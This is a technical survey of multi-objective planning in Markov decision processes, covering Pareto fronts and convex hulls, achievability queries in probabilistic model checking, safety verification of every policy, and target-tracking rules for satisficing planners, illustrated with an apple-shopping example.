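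In the shopping problem, the outer square extends about 4.2 units beyond the triangle's edge from (0, 0) to (6, 6), and about 2.7 units beyond the edge from (0, 0) to (3, 6), so the next query maximizes a − e. The maximum is 0, so the first edge is final and half of the square is cut away. The following query maximizes e − 2a, the outward direction from the other edge, and finds the missing corner (2, 5). After six queries, the inner approximation is the whole achievable set, and the outer approximation has an area of 11.75. Two more queries, one for each new edge, confirm that nothing lies beyond them.

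Each query after the first four either finds a new corner or confirms an edge, so the procedure ends after finitely many queries. A planner can also stop early, knowing how far apart the approximations still are. If it only needs to check a single target, it can stop as soon as the queries show whether that target is achievable. With more than two metrics, flat faces replace edges, and the planner has to recompute the hull whenever it finds a new corner.

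Trying weights from a regular grid is simpler but wastes queries. In the sensor problem that Luo and Pappas study, with a channel that delivers 30% of reports, the same policy is optimal for every transmission price between 108.7 and 178.1, so all queries in this range return the same corner. A grid can also skip a corner that is optimal only for a narrow range of weights, and the planner would not know it was missing.

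### How many corners there are

The number of corners limits both methods. Suppose a household walks past 50 stalls and either buys or skips the item at each one, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic plans. The achievable set is the Minkowski sum of 50 segments, one per stall. If the items' vectors point in sufficiently different directions, this set has 100 corners with two metrics, 2,452 with three and 463,052 with five. The number of corners grows much more slowly with stalls than with metrics.

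Sums are easy to compute with two metrics, because the boundary of the sum of two polygons consists of their edges sorted by direction. The sum therefore has at most as many edges as the two polygons together. With more metrics, corners can combine in many more ways. According to Barrett and Narayanan, adding two hulls with n corners each in d dimensions takes up to the order of n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋ operations, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With four metrics and 100 corners, one sum takes about 10⁸ operations, and the algorithm needs such sums at every update. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weighting, so the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states.

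To reduce the work, they suggest storing a reason for each point's status, such as a direction in which the point is extreme, and keeping the old hull if the reasons still hold after the next update. They also suggest computing only the part of the hull that matters for positive weights, which divides the work by about 2ᵈ. We can use this second saving for a planner with a target set only if we know which side of the polytope its targets will lie on. Barrett and Narayanan thought that up to about five reward components would not be an undue burden, which seems optimistic for the whole polytope, given the 50 stalls.

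### Walking from corner to corner

Recent exact methods solve a one-reward problem only once and then move along the edges of the polytope. Li and colleagues prove that, in discounted models, the two deterministic policies at the ends of an edge differ in just one state with probability one if the transition probabilities and rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

Their algorithm finds a first corner of the Pareto front with one weighted-sum query. It evaluates every policy that differs from that corner's policy in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and computes the convex hull of the rest together with the corner. They prove that this small hull has the same Pareto-front faces at the corner as the full polytope. A face belongs to the front if some nonnegative combination of the outward directions of the surfaces meeting there is positive in every objective.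 The algorithm stores these faces, moves to their other corners, and repeats until it has explored every corner it finds.

An MDP with eight states and seven actions has about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 others that differ from it in exactly one state. Evaluating a fixed policy also takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. Optimistic linear support, by contrast, must solve a planning problem for every corner.

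Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on models with five or eight states. With three objectives and five to seven actions, it found every face of the true front. The comparison method, which takes the hull of all non-dominated deterministic policies, became impractical as the number of actions grew. With four objectives, the running time of optimistic linear support rose much faster than that of the new algorithm. Li and colleagues tested only very small models, and they leave for future work the case where the model is unknown and evaluation errors could distort the front.

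The proof assumes that an episode can start in any state, and the shopping problem shows why. Suppose the algorithm has reached the policy of staying at home, with the premium pack as the purchase the shopper would make at the market. Changing one choice can lead to walking for the premium pack, (3, 6), or taking the bus for it, (2, 5), but not to (6, 6), which requires changes both at home and at the market. The algorithm would then wrongly include the edge from (0, 0) to (3, 6) in the front. If some episodes started at the market, the choice of purchase would affect the expected total even under a stay-at-home policy, and the algorithm would not treat all three such policies as the same corner.

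Luo and Pappas prove the one-state property for the occupancy polytope under average costs, where it holds without exceptions. With |S| states and |A| actions, each corner has at most |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours on the front. In their sensor problem, the threshold structure leaves only two candidates, the next lower and the next higher threshold. They demonstrate the method on a model of a two-link pendulum robot but do not compare its running time with that of other methods.

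Both papers focus on the front, but as Li and colleagues point out, the walk can also compute the full polytope if the planner keeps the dominated neighbours too and follows every edge. The amount of computation then depends on the total number of corners, so a planner with 50 stalls and five metrics would still have hundreds of thousands of corners to visit.

### One network for all weightings

When a model has too many states for a table, researchers often train a single neural network that takes the user's weights as input and outputs a policy for them. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) uses such a network to control radio links in a simulated 5G network. The controller is trained by envelope Q-learning, a neural-network method related to convex hull value iteration. Envelope Q-learning optimizes over the outer surface of the vector values. A separate component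 adjusts the weights until the controller meets the operator's requirements, so the operator doesn't have to choose the weights by hand.

Weighted sums are awkward for this purpose, because a small change in the weights can make the best plan jump, as the shopper's does when the value of an apple passes one euro. Qiu and colleagues also found that the weights give users poor control over the solution, and they favour Tchebycheff scalarization, which picks an ideal value for each objective and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from it. Suppose the shopper's ideal is six apples for no money, with weight ω on apples and 1 − ω on euros. On the front, where a apples cost a euros, the largest weighted shortfall is smallest when ω(6 − a) = (1 − ω)a, which gives a = 6ω. Raising ω from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the plan from 2.4 to 3 apples, without a jump.

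Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use a smoothed version of this score in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. For models small enough for a table, they prove that each choice of positive weights leads to exactly one vector on the front, that every vector on the front belongs to some choice of weights, and that the vector changes continuously with the weights as long as none of them is too close to zero. Their algorithm updates the policy in small steps, penalizing large changes from the previous one, and after k steps its gap from the best score is at most proportional to 1/k. In a test with 100 sets of weights on a model with four states and two actions, weighted sums returned only the corners of the front, while the new algorithm spread its solutions along the edges.

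The proofs do not cover neural networks, so Kubo and colleagues tested them in experiments. They compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds and two million training steps. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region that a method's solutions dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. Their full method ranked 1.75 on average, where 1 is best, against 3.00 for a simpler variant of their own and 3.75 to 4.25 for the other four. Its lead was small on expected utility, the average score over many choices of weights, where it ranked 3.12 against 3.38 to 3.88 for the others, and the error margins of about half a rank or more overlap.

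The full method was not run on continuous-control tasks because its update is hard to implement stably there. Among methods that learn without a model of the environment, the simpler variant tied for first place on hypervolume, with an average rank of 2.00. Among methods that learn such a model, it came first, with an average rank of 1.25.

Average ranks show which method did better, but not how much of the true front it missed. A planner with a target set can run a trained policy many times to estimate one achievable vector, so a network can help build an inner approximation, up to sampling error. It can't supply a reliable outer approximation, because a half-space is valid only if no better policy exists for its weights, and training doesn't guarantee that the policy it finds is the best one. The network learns only the front, so the planner would also have to train it on negative weights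 to learn about corners such as (3, 6) and (2, 5).

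## How can one test whether a particular target is achievable?

A user with one target in mind doesn't need to compute the whole achievable set, and testing the target can be far easier. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) construct MDPs with only two objectives in which the number of corners on the Pareto front grows faster than any power of the number of states. No algorithm can list that many corners in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size. Their algorithm can still decide in polynomial time whether a given vector is achievable.

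Most such tests come from probabilistic model checking, in which software verifies that a system with random behaviour meets a specification. For example, the probability that a network loses a message may have to stay below 0.05. PRISM and Storm are two of the main programs for this.

### Three queries

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) defines two other queries besides the achievability query, which tests a bound on every metric. A numerical query finds the best value of one metric given bounds on the others, and a Pareto query finds the whole Pareto front.

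The shopper might ask, "Can I get at least 4 apples for at most 3 euros, on average?" This is an achievability query, and the answer is no. "How many apples can I get for at most 3 euros?" is a numerical query, and the answer is 3. The Pareto query returns the edge from (0, 0) to (6, 6), and the shopper can read both answers from it. A bound can also apply to a total over a fixed number of steps.

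### Adding the target to the flow constraints

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The flow constraints on the visit table x are linear, and so are the formulas for the expected totals. To test a target, we can therefore add its bounds to the flow constraints and have a solver look for a table that satisfies everything. For the shopper's query, the added bounds are:

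3 · x(market, one) + 6 · x(market, two) + 3 · x(market, premium) ≥ 4

x(home, bus) + 3 · x(market, one) + 6 · x(market, two) + 6 · x(market, premium) ≤ 3

No table satisfies both. Expected euros minus expected apples equals x(home, bus) + 3 · x(market, premium), which cannot be negative, so no plan has more expected apples than expected euros.

Etessami and colleagues use a program of this kind to test bounds on the probabilities of reaching several sets of target states. Its variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and the probability of ending in each target state. Without discounting, some visit counts could be infinite, so the algorithm first removes every state from which the planner cannot reach any target. They prove that the program has a solution exactly when some policy meets the bounds. The planner can recover a memoryless policy from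 the visit counts.

Testing a strict bound, such as a probability greater than 0.9, requires one more variable, z. The program requires the probability to be at least 0.9 + z and maximizes z. The strict bound is achievable exactly when the largest z is positive.

The same approach works for the aspiration square, which adds four inequalities. One solution is the visit table of the earlier lottery that reaches the square's centre: x(home, stay) = x(home, walk) = 1/4, x(home, bus) = 1/2, x(market, two) = 1/4 and x(market, premium) = 1/3. Under the corresponding memoryless policy, the agent buys two packs with probability 3/7 whenever it reaches the market, and the premium pack otherwise. An order such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each also consists of linear inequalities, so it can be added to the program in the same way.

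Some specifications describe the whole course of a process, for example that a server eventually answers every request. Etessami and colleagues handle these by building a larger MDP whose states also record progress on each specification, then testing reachability in it. The resulting policy may need both memory and randomization in the original MDP.

### Separating the target from the known points

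A linear program has variables for every state-action pair, which takes a lot of memory when a model has hundreds of thousands of states. Verification programs therefore usually rely on value iteration, which repeats the Bellman recursion until the values stop changing. Forejt and colleagues found a way to test targets using only value iteration. Their method solves a series of weighted-sum problems, choosing the weights for each one to help determine whether the target is achievable.

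The algorithm first negates every metric that has an upper bound, so that more of everything is better. The shopper's points become (apples, −euros), and the target becomes r = (4, −3). The algorithm then keeps a list of the points it has found. A point counts as covered if some lottery over the listed points does at least as well on every metric. As long as r is not covered, the algorithm repeats these steps:

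1. Find nonnegative weights w under which r scores higher than every listed point.
2. Solve the MDP with the weighted sum as its only reward, which gives a policy with expected total q.
3. If q scores lower than r, stop and answer no.
4. Otherwise, add q to the list.

If r becomes covered, the answer is yes. A sensible way to begin is to maximize each metric alone. After that, Forejt and colleagues recommend choosing the weights that put the most distance between r and the listed points. For the shopper, this takes three queries:

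| Weights on (apples, −euros) | Best plan | Its point | Its score | Score of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Walk, buy two packs | (6, −6) | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | Stay at home | (0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| (½, ½) | Stay at home (tied with others) | (0, 0) | 0 | ½ |

After two queries, lotteries between the two plans achieve 4 apples for 4 euros, but not the target of 4 apples for 3 euros. The third query rules the target out. Its direction in the original units is (1, −1), so a plan's score is its apples minus its euros. No plan scores above zero, but the target scores 1. If the algorithm had started with this direction, one query would have been enough.

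A "no" is always correct, because a policy that met all the bounds would score at least as high as r under any nonnegative weights, and no policy scores higher than q. The algorithm also always ends. Each new q scores at least as high as r, and so higher than every listed point, so it lies on a face of the achievable set that contains none of the earlier points. A polytope has finitely many faces, although in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the model.

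When the target is achievable, the algorithm also provides a policy that achieves it. For "at least 2.25 apples for at most 4.25 euros", the first two queries suffice, since a fair coin toss between staying at home and buying two packs yields (3, 3) in expectation. In general, the policy is a random choice among the listed policies.

Numerical queries use nearly the same procedure, except that the algorithm raises the target as it finds plans. To find the most apples for 3 euros, it starts with a target of 0 apples, the lowest possible number. Once it has found the plans (6, −6) and (0, 0), it can raise the target to 3 apples, because choosing between them with a coin toss gives 3 apples for 3 euros on average. A query with equal weights then shows that no plan scores higher than this point, so 3 is the maximum.

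### Faster tests and more kinds of objective

Forejt and colleagues built the method into PRISM and compared it with an earlier linear-programming version on an ordinary PC with 8 GB of memory. On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and the new method took 0.87 seconds. With 181,129 states, the linear program ran out of memory, while the new method took 2.8 seconds. The speedup varied a lot between models and was only about threefold on one. The largest model the new method solved, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took just over an hour.

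The method was fast partly because each numerical query took only two to eight steps, far below the exponential worst case. Tracing a whole front took at most 11 steps with two objectives, but about 60 with three. The benchmarks, from 2012, all had two or three objectives, so they do not show how many steps the method would need for a target that constrains ten metrics.

Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, extended the method to long-run averages and implemented it in Storm, so a user can now combine an average with a total. In their example, one policy earns an average of 4 per unit of time but has an expected one-off cost of 2, while another earns 3 at no cost. Choosing between the two policies at random, with different probabilities, gives every trade-off on the line that joins them. Their implementation was also faster than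 the linear-programming tool for long-run averages.

The algorithm also allows for inexact solvers. Each query returns a policy and an upper bound on what any policy could score, and the policy's score may fall below the bound by a small ε. The algorithm uses the policy for its list of achievable points and the upper bound to exclude targets, so a slightly suboptimal policy cannot make it exclude an achievable target.

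*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* adds a fourth type, the convex query, in which the policy must satisfy a set of hard objectives and balance the soft ones as well as possible within that limit. The motivating example is a self-driving car whose neural network sometimes receives its observations late, so a switch has to decide how long to wait before handing control to a simpler, rule-based controller. Avoiding collisions is a hard objective, while driving smoothly and efficiently are soft ones. The accompanying program, MOPMC, runs on graphics processors and scales better than PRISM and Storm in both model size and number of objectives.

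### Why mixed signs cause trouble

Forejt and colleagues restrict the metrics that a query may contain. No metric may take negative values, and a total with a lower bound must not be able to grow without limit. If the totals have no step limit, their bounds must also be all lower bounds or all upper bounds.

The shopper's query breaks the last of these rules because it sets a lower bound on apples and an upper bound on euros. Once the algorithm negates the euros, its weighted sum contains both gains and losses. In a process that can go on forever, such a sum may keep oscillating, in which case value iteration never converges.

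The restriction doesn't apply when the totals have a step limit. The shopping trip ends after two steps, so the user can set the limit to two and run the test as above. A step limit also works for any acyclic model, since an episode cannot have more steps than the model has states. For probabilities of reaching a state, a small change to the model can reverse the direction of a bound. The restriction therefore matters mainly for undiscounted models in which the planner can return to earlier states, where the user has to make sure that the weighted totals are well defined.

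### Targets with upper and lower limits

In all these queries, each metric has a preferred direction, and a policy may do better than the bound set for that metric. Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, explain that this makes the achievable set downward closed. If some policy attains a vector, every vector that is no higher on any metric also counts as achievable.

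In one example, a robot has five units of time to reach a goal five squares away. A fast step covers two squares but causes a breakdown 30% of the time, and a slow step covers one square with a 5% risk of breakdown. A cautious plan reaches the goal with probability 0.86 and leaves about 1.3 units of time on average. A bolder plan that opens with a fast step reaches it with probability 0.67 and leaves about 2.6. To reach the goal with probability at least 0.74 and have at least 2.09 units of time left on average, the robot can follow the cautious plan with probability 0.4 and the bolder one otherwise.

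Programs like the robot's can have infinitely many states, and then the expected returns of policies may come arbitrarily close to a point on the boundary of the achievable set without reaching it. Verscht and colleagues therefore compute the "almost achievable" points, which include these limits. In a finite acyclic model, the achievable set contains its boundary, so the achievable and almost achievable points are the same.

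A user with an aspiration set objects to overshooting, so a one-sided query can wrongly suggest that the target is achievable. Suppose the shopper's target is 1 apple for 5 euros, with a tolerance of 0.25 on each. Walking to buy one pack yields 3 apples for 3 euros, which satisfies the query "at least 0.75 apples for at most 5.25 euros". But no policy meets both tolerances. Apples cost at most 2.5 euros each, so a policy that buys at most 1.25 apples on average spends at most 3.125 euros on average, and the target requires at least 4.75.

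Two-sided limits can be expressed as one-sided queries if the user lists each metric twice. Apples, for example, appear once with a lower bound of 0.75 and once negated with a lower bound of −1.25. The algorithm puts nonnegative weights on both copies, which together amount to a positive or negative weight on apples. In the same way, any flat side of a target polytope can become an objective, defined as the weighted sum of metrics that the side limits. This increases the number of objectives, and every two-sided limit makes the signs mixed, so in models with cycles the user needs a step limit or discounting. For probabilities, Etessami and colleagues have an easier solution, which replaces "at most 0.1" with a lower bound of 0.9 on the opposite event. Even an exact probability then becomes a pair of ordinary bounds.

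The algorithm now searches for a direction that separates the listed points from the whole aspiration set. For the square around (2.5, 4), suppose it starts with the plan of staying at home, (0, 0). The nearest point of the square is the corner (2.25, 3.75), so the algorithm maximizes 3a + 5e and finds the plan of walking to buy two packs, (6, 6). The lotteries between these two plans lie on the line e = a, and the square lies above it. The next direction is therefore e − a, which rewards spending and penalizes apples. The best plans for this direction include walking to buy the premium pack, (3, 6). The triangle between the three plans contains the centre of the square, which the shopper reaches by staying at home with probability 1/3, buying two packs with probability 1/6, and buying the premium pack with probability 1/2.

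An algorithm for one-sided queries would never have tried the direction e − a, because it cannot put negative weight on apples or savings. It would have found only two policies, staying at home and buying two packs, which are not enough to reach the square.

### Some policy or every policy

The tests so far check whether at least one policy has expected returns in the target set. In safety verification, engineers often need to know whether every policy does, because users, an adversary or an unknown component may make the choices instead of the planner. At least one policy meets the target exactly when the achievable set overlaps it, and every policy does exactly when the achievable set lies entirely inside it.

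Some policies can meet a target when others do not, as in this example adapted from *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026). A system can fail in two ways. One action leads to each failure with probability 0.005, and another leads to them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. The designer wants to limit the chance that two independent runs end in the same failure, which is p₁² + p₂². This chance is 50 in a million for the first action and 82 in a million for the second. If the limit is 60 in a million, some policy is safe but not every policy is. If the limit is 90 in a million, every policy is safe. This includes policies that choose between the actions at random, because the sum of squares is convex and so cannot exceed 82 in a million for any mixture of the two.

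One can sometimes check a claim about every policy by looking for a single policy that violates it. Etessami and colleagues use this to verify a large system one component at a time. To prove that a component meets its guarantee whenever its inputs satisfy some assumption, they check whether any policy satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee. If none does, the component is correct.

If a test shows that every policy's expected return lies in a planner's aspiration set, the planner can choose its actions entirely on other grounds, such as safety.

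### Checking every policy by refinement

We could check every policy directly by computing all the corners of the achievable set, but there may be far too many. Watanabe and Unno instead proposed a form of counterexample-guided refinement, which Bao and colleagues describe and extend. The algorithm starts with a crude outer approximation U of the achievable set and looks for a point of U outside the safe region S. That point may not be achievable, so the algorithm runs a weighted-sum query. If the query returns a policy whose expected returns lie outside S, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the query's upper bound to cut a piece off U and searches again. Once U lies entirely inside S, every policy is safe.

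For the two failures, with probabilities in thousandths and a limit of p₁² + p₂² ≤ 90, the algorithm starts with all pairs of probabilities that sum to at most 1,000. Two queries show that p₁ ≤ 9 and p₂ ≤ 5. The corner (9, 5) of the remaining rectangle is outside the safe region, because its squares sum to 106. A third query finds that the maximum of 9p₁ + 5p₂ is 86, so no policy reaches that corner, where the value would be 106. With this constraint added, the outermost corners are (9, 1) and about (6.8, 5), with sums of squares of 82 and 71. Both corners are within the limit, so every policy is safe.

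How many queries this takes depends on the choice of direction. The support function h_A(w) of a set A is the largest value of w · x over the points x in A, and so measures how far the set extends in the direction w. Bao and colleagues give each direction the score

(h_U(w) − h_S(w)) / h_E(w)

and choose the direction with the highest score. The numerator is the distance by which U sticks out of the safe region, and E is a set that the user chooses as the unit of measurement. They prove that the highest score, if positive, is the smallest ε for which S enlarged by ε copies of E contains U. If E is the part of the Euclidean unit ball with nonnegative coordinates, this gives Watanabe and Unno's original rule. The alternatives are a unit cube, and the safe region itself, which they call the gauge rule.

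Suppose the safe region is p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1/4 and U is the rectangle that extends to (3/4, 1/4). The Euclidean rule gives the weights (2/3, 1/3), the cube rule (1, 0), and the gauge rule (1/2, 1/2). Only the gauge rule weights p₁ and p₂ equally, as the safety requirement does, so a single query with its weights is enough to decide the question if the solver is exact.

Bao and colleagues tested the rules on grid worlds, robot missions and network routing, with 4 to 10 kinds of failure and curved safe regions. Half of the 24 cases were safe and half unsafe, and each run could use at most 50 queries. They also included two "sandwich" methods, which approximate the achievable set as a whole without considering the safe region. The totals for the 12 safe cases were:

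| Method | Cases decided | Queries | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge rule | 12 | 78 | 105 |
| Euclidean rule | 10 | 247 | 3,317 |
| Cube rule | 9 | 284 | 894 |
| Sandwich, polyhedral gauge | 9 | 312 | 4,161 |
| Sandwich, epsilon indicator | 5 | 441 | 4,881 |

The totals include runs that stopped without a decision, so the weaker methods would have needed more queries to finish. All three rules decided all 12 unsafe cases, where finding one bad policy settles the case. The gauge rule needed 24 queries, while the other two needed 58 each. The sandwich methods decided nine of the 12.

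On the safe cases, the Euclidean rule spent over 90% of its time choosing directions, because each projection onto the safe region requires solving an optimization problem. The other two rules need only a one-dimensional search. All three have to list the corners of U, which becomes harder with more kinds of failure. In one case with ten kinds of failure, the cube rule stopped at this step because of numerical problems. Bao and colleagues built the benchmarks themselves because they knew of no existing collection, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

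Their rules assume that lowering a failure probability never makes a safe system unsafe, so they need only nonnegative weights. The same doesn't hold for an aspiration set with lower limits, because lowering a value can move it out of the set. But if the set is a polytope, testing whether every policy lands in it takes only one weighted-sum query per flat side. The shopper's square has four sides, and the first query is enough to show that some policies miss it, because the largest achievable number of apples is 6 and the square allows at most 2.75.

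## How does a planner keep one target number achievable at every step?

The tests so far check a target for the whole episode before the first step. Once the planner starts acting, chance may take it to a state where that target no longer makes sense, so it needs a new target for each state it reaches. With a single metric, this problem has a complete and fairly simple solution because the achievable set is an interval.

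### The achievable interval

Two ordinary planning problems give the ends of the interval. One policy maximizes the expected total of the metric and another minimizes it. Write V⁺(s) and V⁻(s) for their expected future totals from state s, and Q⁺(s, a) and Q⁻(s, a) for the same totals after taking action a there. By the Bellman recursion, V⁺(s) is the largest Q⁺(s, a), V⁻(s) is the smallest Q⁻(s, a), and

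Q⁺(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V⁺(s′) )

The same formula links Q⁻ to V⁻. The achievable totals from s form the interval from V⁻(s) to V⁺(s), and those after taking action a there form the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a).

If we count only apples, the shopper's achievable sets are the intervals [3, 6] at the market and after choosing to walk, [2, 4] after choosing the bus, and [0, 6] at home. The shopper can reach any expected number in [0, 6] by choosing randomly at the start between the policies that minimize and maximize apples, but would then go to one extreme or the other on every trip.

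### Subtracting what has come in

A natural rule for a planner is to subtract each reward it receives from the return it wants. Some AI systems use this rule, including the Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action from what has happened so far and the return still wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the user sets a desired return and the program updates it this way after each step. With discounting, the program would also divide the remainder by γ, because the return from the next state is discounted starting one step later.

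The rule can fail when chance is involved. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, a report on an internship that Heitzig supervised, gives a counterexample with a target of 10. The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one branch, the planner receives 15, so its remaining target is −5, but no action there can lower the total and the episode ends with 15. In the other branch, it receives 1, then collects the remaining 9 and finishes with 10. The expected total is 12.5.

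To average 10, the planner would have had to aim for a total of 5 in the second branch to offset the excess in the first. Subtraction can't do this, because it uses only the reward in the branch that occurred.

The same problem occurs with the bus. Suppose the shopper wants 2.5 apples and takes the bus. The ride brings no apples, so the target is still 2.5 at the market, where the closest option is one pack of 3. If the bus fails, the shopper gets none. The average is therefore ⅔ · 3 = 2, although the bus interval [2, 4] contains 2.5.

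Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, report the same limit for safety budgets. Their planner maximizes reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. They subtract each cost from the budget and allow only actions whose smallest expected future cost fits within the remaining budget. This works in deterministic environments but not in stochastic ones, where, for example, an unlucky early cost can leave less budget than even the lowest-cost continuation needs. In stochastic environments, they track a different quantity.

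Systems that learn from recorded episodes can also mistake luck for a good choice of action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling game that has three actions. One always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Both appear in the episodes that ended with 1, so a network trained to imitate those episodes learns to use both. Given a target of 1, it gambles a third of the time and averages about −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the losing gambles never appear among the examples for that target. The paper's method groups episodes so that a group's label carries no information about luck, and uses the group's average return as the target. On the gambling game, Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the best possible score, this method scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. Conditioning on the raw return scored −0.02, 0.8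 and 0.57.

### Two conditions

Dumas states two conditions that a rule for updating targets should meet. Write e(s) for the target that the planner holds in state s.

- Feasibility: e(s) lies between V⁻(s) and V⁺(s) in every state the planner reaches.
- Consistency: e(s) equals the expected value of f(s, a, s′) + e(s′), averaged over the planner's own lottery between actions and over the next state.

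Consistency means that the amount collected so far plus the remaining target has the same average at every step. Feasibility requires the remaining target to be 0 at the end of the episode, so the average amount collected by then must equal the original target.

Subtraction keeps the targets consistent but not always feasible, and the average return misses the original target by exactly the average remainder. In the counterexample, the planner finishes with −5 left over in half of all episodes, or −2.5 on average, so its average return is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. In the bus example, the shopper has 2.5 apples left to find when the bus fails and −0.5 after buying a pack. The remainder averages 0.5, so the shopper gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 apples on average. Moving an infeasible target to the nearest feasible value makes the targets feasible but breaks consistency, and the planner in the counterexample still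 averages 12.5.

Economists use a similar condition for long-term contracts. According to *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), which cites Spear and Srivastava (1987), the standard method treats the promised future payoff as a state variable and adds a "promise-keeping constraint" so that later payoffs match the promise.

### Clip, mix and rescale

Heitzig and his collaborators meet both conditions with an algorithm that needs only the four functions V⁻, V⁺, Q⁻ and Q⁺. In state s with a feasible target e(s), the planner does the following:

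1. For each action a, set an action target e(a), which is the point of the interval [Q⁻(s, a), Q⁺(s, a)] closest to e(s). This is called clipping.
2. Pick an action a₋ whose target is at most e(s) and an action a₊ whose target is at least e(s).
3. Take a₊ with probability p = (e(s) − e(a₋)) / (e(a₊) − e(a₋)), and a₋ otherwise. If the two targets are equal, any p will do.
4. Compute the relative position of the chosen action's target in its interval, λ = (e(a) − Q⁻(s, a)) / (Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)).
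5. Observe the next state s′ and set e(s′) = V⁻(s′) + λ · (V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)).

Step 2 never fails. The interval for the maximizer's action reaches up to V⁺(s), so clipping cannot put that action's target below e(s). Similarly, clipping cannot put the target for the minimizer's action above e(s).

For the shopper, clipping gives these action targets:

| Action at home | Achievable apples | Action target if e(home) = 2.5 | Action target if e(home) = 3.5 |
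|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 and the planner picks staying and the bus. The bus target already equals 2.5, so p = 1 and the shopper takes the bus. This target is (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1/4 of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, the only achievable number is 0, so the target is 0. At the market the planner buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise, which gives 3.75 apples on average. Since the bus arrives with probability ⅔, the expected number of apples over the whole trip is ⅔ · 3.75 = 2.5.

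The planner could equally have picked staying and walking. It would then need to mix only their targets, 0 and 3, and not their intervals, so the shopper would walk with probability 5/6 and buy a single pack. If the target is 3.5, walking and the bus can each meet it exactly, and the planner may choose between them in any way. The market target is 3.5 after walking and 5.25 after a successful bus ride, where the higher target makes up for the failed rides.

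This does not determine expected spending. On the bus plan, the shopper could replace the single pack at the market with the premium pack, which also contains three apples. Expected spending would then rise from 3.5 to 5 euros, while the expected number of apples would stay the same. Buying the premium pack with probability 1/4 and the single pack with probability 1/2 would bring expected spending to 4 euros, the centre of the aspiration square, but a planner that tracks only apples would choose these probabilities by chance, if at all.

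The planner can also reach the target of 10 in the counterexample, in expectation, if it can choose between a further 9 and nothing in the second branch. The interval for the first action then runs from 8 to 12.5, and the target has relative position 4/9. The planner can't change anything in the branch that paid 15. In the other branch, its new target is 4/9 of 9, which is 4. The total is 15 in the first branch and 5 on average in the second, so the expected total is 10.

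### Why it works

The proof goes backwards from the end of the episode. In a terminal state the target is 0 and so is the future total. Now take a state s and suppose that the algorithm meets its target, on average, from every state that can follow. After action a, the expected future total is

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) )

Step 5 makes e(s′) equal to (1 − λ) · V⁻(s′) + λ · V⁺(s′). Since λ is the same for every successor, we can take it out of the sum, and the Bellman recursions turn the rest into

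(1 − λ) · Q⁻(s, a) + λ · Q⁺(s, a) = e(a)

So each action meets its own target on average. The probability p in step 3 makes the two action targets average to e(s), so the state meets its target too. The same argument applies to each earlier state, back to the start of the episode, because the model is finite and acyclic. Every target stays feasible because λ lies between 0 and 1.

The guarantee holds if the model's transition probabilities and expected Deltas are correct and the initial target lies in the achievable interval. Rescaling depends on the exact ends of that interval, which a planner doesn't have if it has to learn them from experience.

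The update does not use the Delta that the planner actually receives. The action's interval includes the average Delta and the successor's interval does not, so moving from one to the other implicitly subtracts that average. If an action has only one possible successor, rescaling and subtraction give the same result.

When an action has several possible successors, ignoring the actual Delta can make the total vary from run to run. Suppose a neighbour gives the shopper either no apples or two, with equal probability, and a stall then sells any number up to ten. The target is 6. The achievable interval is [1, 11], so the target's relative position is 1/2. The planner therefore aims for 5 more apples in both cases and ends up with 5 or 7. Subtraction would aim for 6 or 4 more and always end up with 6, so it is the better rule where every remaining target is achievable. Dima and colleagues give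 a general scheme that permits both rules, since it requires only that the successors' targets be achievable and average out to the action's target.

### Other ways to pass a number on

The algorithm clips the target when it goes from a state to an action and rescales it when it goes from an action to the next state. Rescaling both times would keep targets away from the ends of the intervals, but it would add unnecessary randomness. Suppose a shopper can buy zero apples or one on each of two days and wants one in total. The interval for the first state is [0, 2], with the target of 1 at its midpoint. Rescaling gives targets of 0.5 for buying nothing and 1.5 for buying an apple, so the planner chooses each with probability one half. On the second day the target is 0.5 whichever it chose, so it randomizes equally again. The shopper ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples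 a quarter of the time. With clipping, both actions keep the target of 1, and the shopper always buys exactly one apple.

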